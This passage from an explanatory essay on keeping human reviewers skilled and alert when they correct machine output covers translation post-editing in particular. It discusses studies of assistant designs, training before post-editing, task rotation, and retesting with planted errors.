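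About as many people asked for a full answer at least once with comments as without. But after asking for one, people asked again on the next problem 70% of the time without comments and 56% of the time with them. The comments seem to have interrupted a habit, although they did not make people better at predicting their own scores. Maier and colleagues also checked whether the comments mostly helped people who already did well, a concern researchers have raised about such measures, and found no sign of it.

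The evidence that comments improved the later scores is thin. The 95% range for the effect just includes zero, and the result counts as significant only because the researchers had announced in advance that they would use a one-sided test for improvement. There was also little damage to prevent, since people with the plain assistant did not do reliably worse than people who never had AI. The test came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

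Maier and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant did little harm because people had to ask for the answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. That explanation is uncertain, because participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments also had to ask, if only by typing one word, and 61% said they had used the assistant mainly for answers. But a post-editor usually gets the draft without asking. Translation software could show the source first and the draft only on request. It could also show post-editors messages about their habits, such as "You accepted 48 of the last 50 sentences without changing them." Post-editors might then read more of the Spanish, or they might just make more needless changes. A company could find out which by planting errors in the drafts.

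Other designs are meant to teach the reviewer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes that software explain how its choice differs from the mistake the user would probably make. This suits errors caused by missing knowledge. Yamada's students who thought that "turned to NeXT" meant changing employers would not have found the error by looking harder. An explanation of the phrase might have helped them with that text and the next, provided the engine had interpreted the phrase correctly.

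Hugenroth and colleagues use questions instead. Their tool analyses the argument of an essay, and its chatbot asks about weak steps until the writer sees the problem. Only seven people have tried the tool, four of them with the chatbot. One said it "let me think for myself", and one complained that it had asked about something the next sentences explained. The underlying model judged the logic of test arguments correctly 87% of the time, so it would regularly question sound reasoning or miss a flaw. For a post-editor, the equivalent would be a question such as "According to the source, should the patient stop or continue?" The post-editor would have to work out the answer, but would still depend on the software to choose which passages to question.

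*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes that when a person and a machine share control of a task such as driving, the machine's assistance should take into account how much the person can learn from the current situation. A translation company could apply this idea by giving each translator sentences to translate without a machine draft, chosen to be difficult for that translator but within their ability.

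### Training, rotation and retesting

The simplest way to protect trainees' skills is to teach them to do the work themselves before they correct machine drafts. The FAA calls manual flight the foundation of a pilot's other technical skills, and wants pilots to develop it from the beginning of their training. A translation course could likewise have students translate for a year or two before they correct any drafts. Consistent with this approach, the programmers who learned Trio without AI were better at finding faults, and the students in Szeged got somewhat better at post-editing without any training in it. But neither study compared teaching the work first with teaching correction first over a whole course, and students who start post-editing late have less time to learn a translation engine's typical errors.

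Experienced people could alternate between producing and checking. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied changed position at the checkpoint about every 20 minutes, which probably helps them stay alert, but rotation that preserves a skill would have to regularly give the reviewer something to produce. A translator might post-edit most projects and translate every fifth one from scratch, and a programmer might write one feature by hand for every few that an agent writes. A translation company would lose least by having its translators work from scratch on the texts its engine translates worst, but then they would get no practice on the routine leaflets in which a missing "not" is easiest to overlook.

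Periodic tests show whether practice is working and give people a reason to practise, though they do not preserve a skill by themselves. The Finnish accounting firm offered courses for years but never tested anyone. In airport security, European rules prescribe extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and many have to pass a recertification before they go back to work.

A test can also become too familiar. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the compulsory exercises so well that the results may not reflect their true skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as a landing approach flown by eye from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. A translator's test should likewise use a new text each time, and it should be long enough to give a reliable score. On a single page with ten difficult passages, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so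 one bad day could be mistaken for skill loss.

An employer would learn more from testing post-editors on both catching planted errors and translating unaided than from either test alone. If a post-editor catches a smaller share of planted errors but still translates as well unaided, the likely cause is complacency or a heavier workload, and more translation practice would waste money. If both results get worse, the person may be losing the skill. The employer also needs a score from before each person started post-editing, to compare with the later ones.
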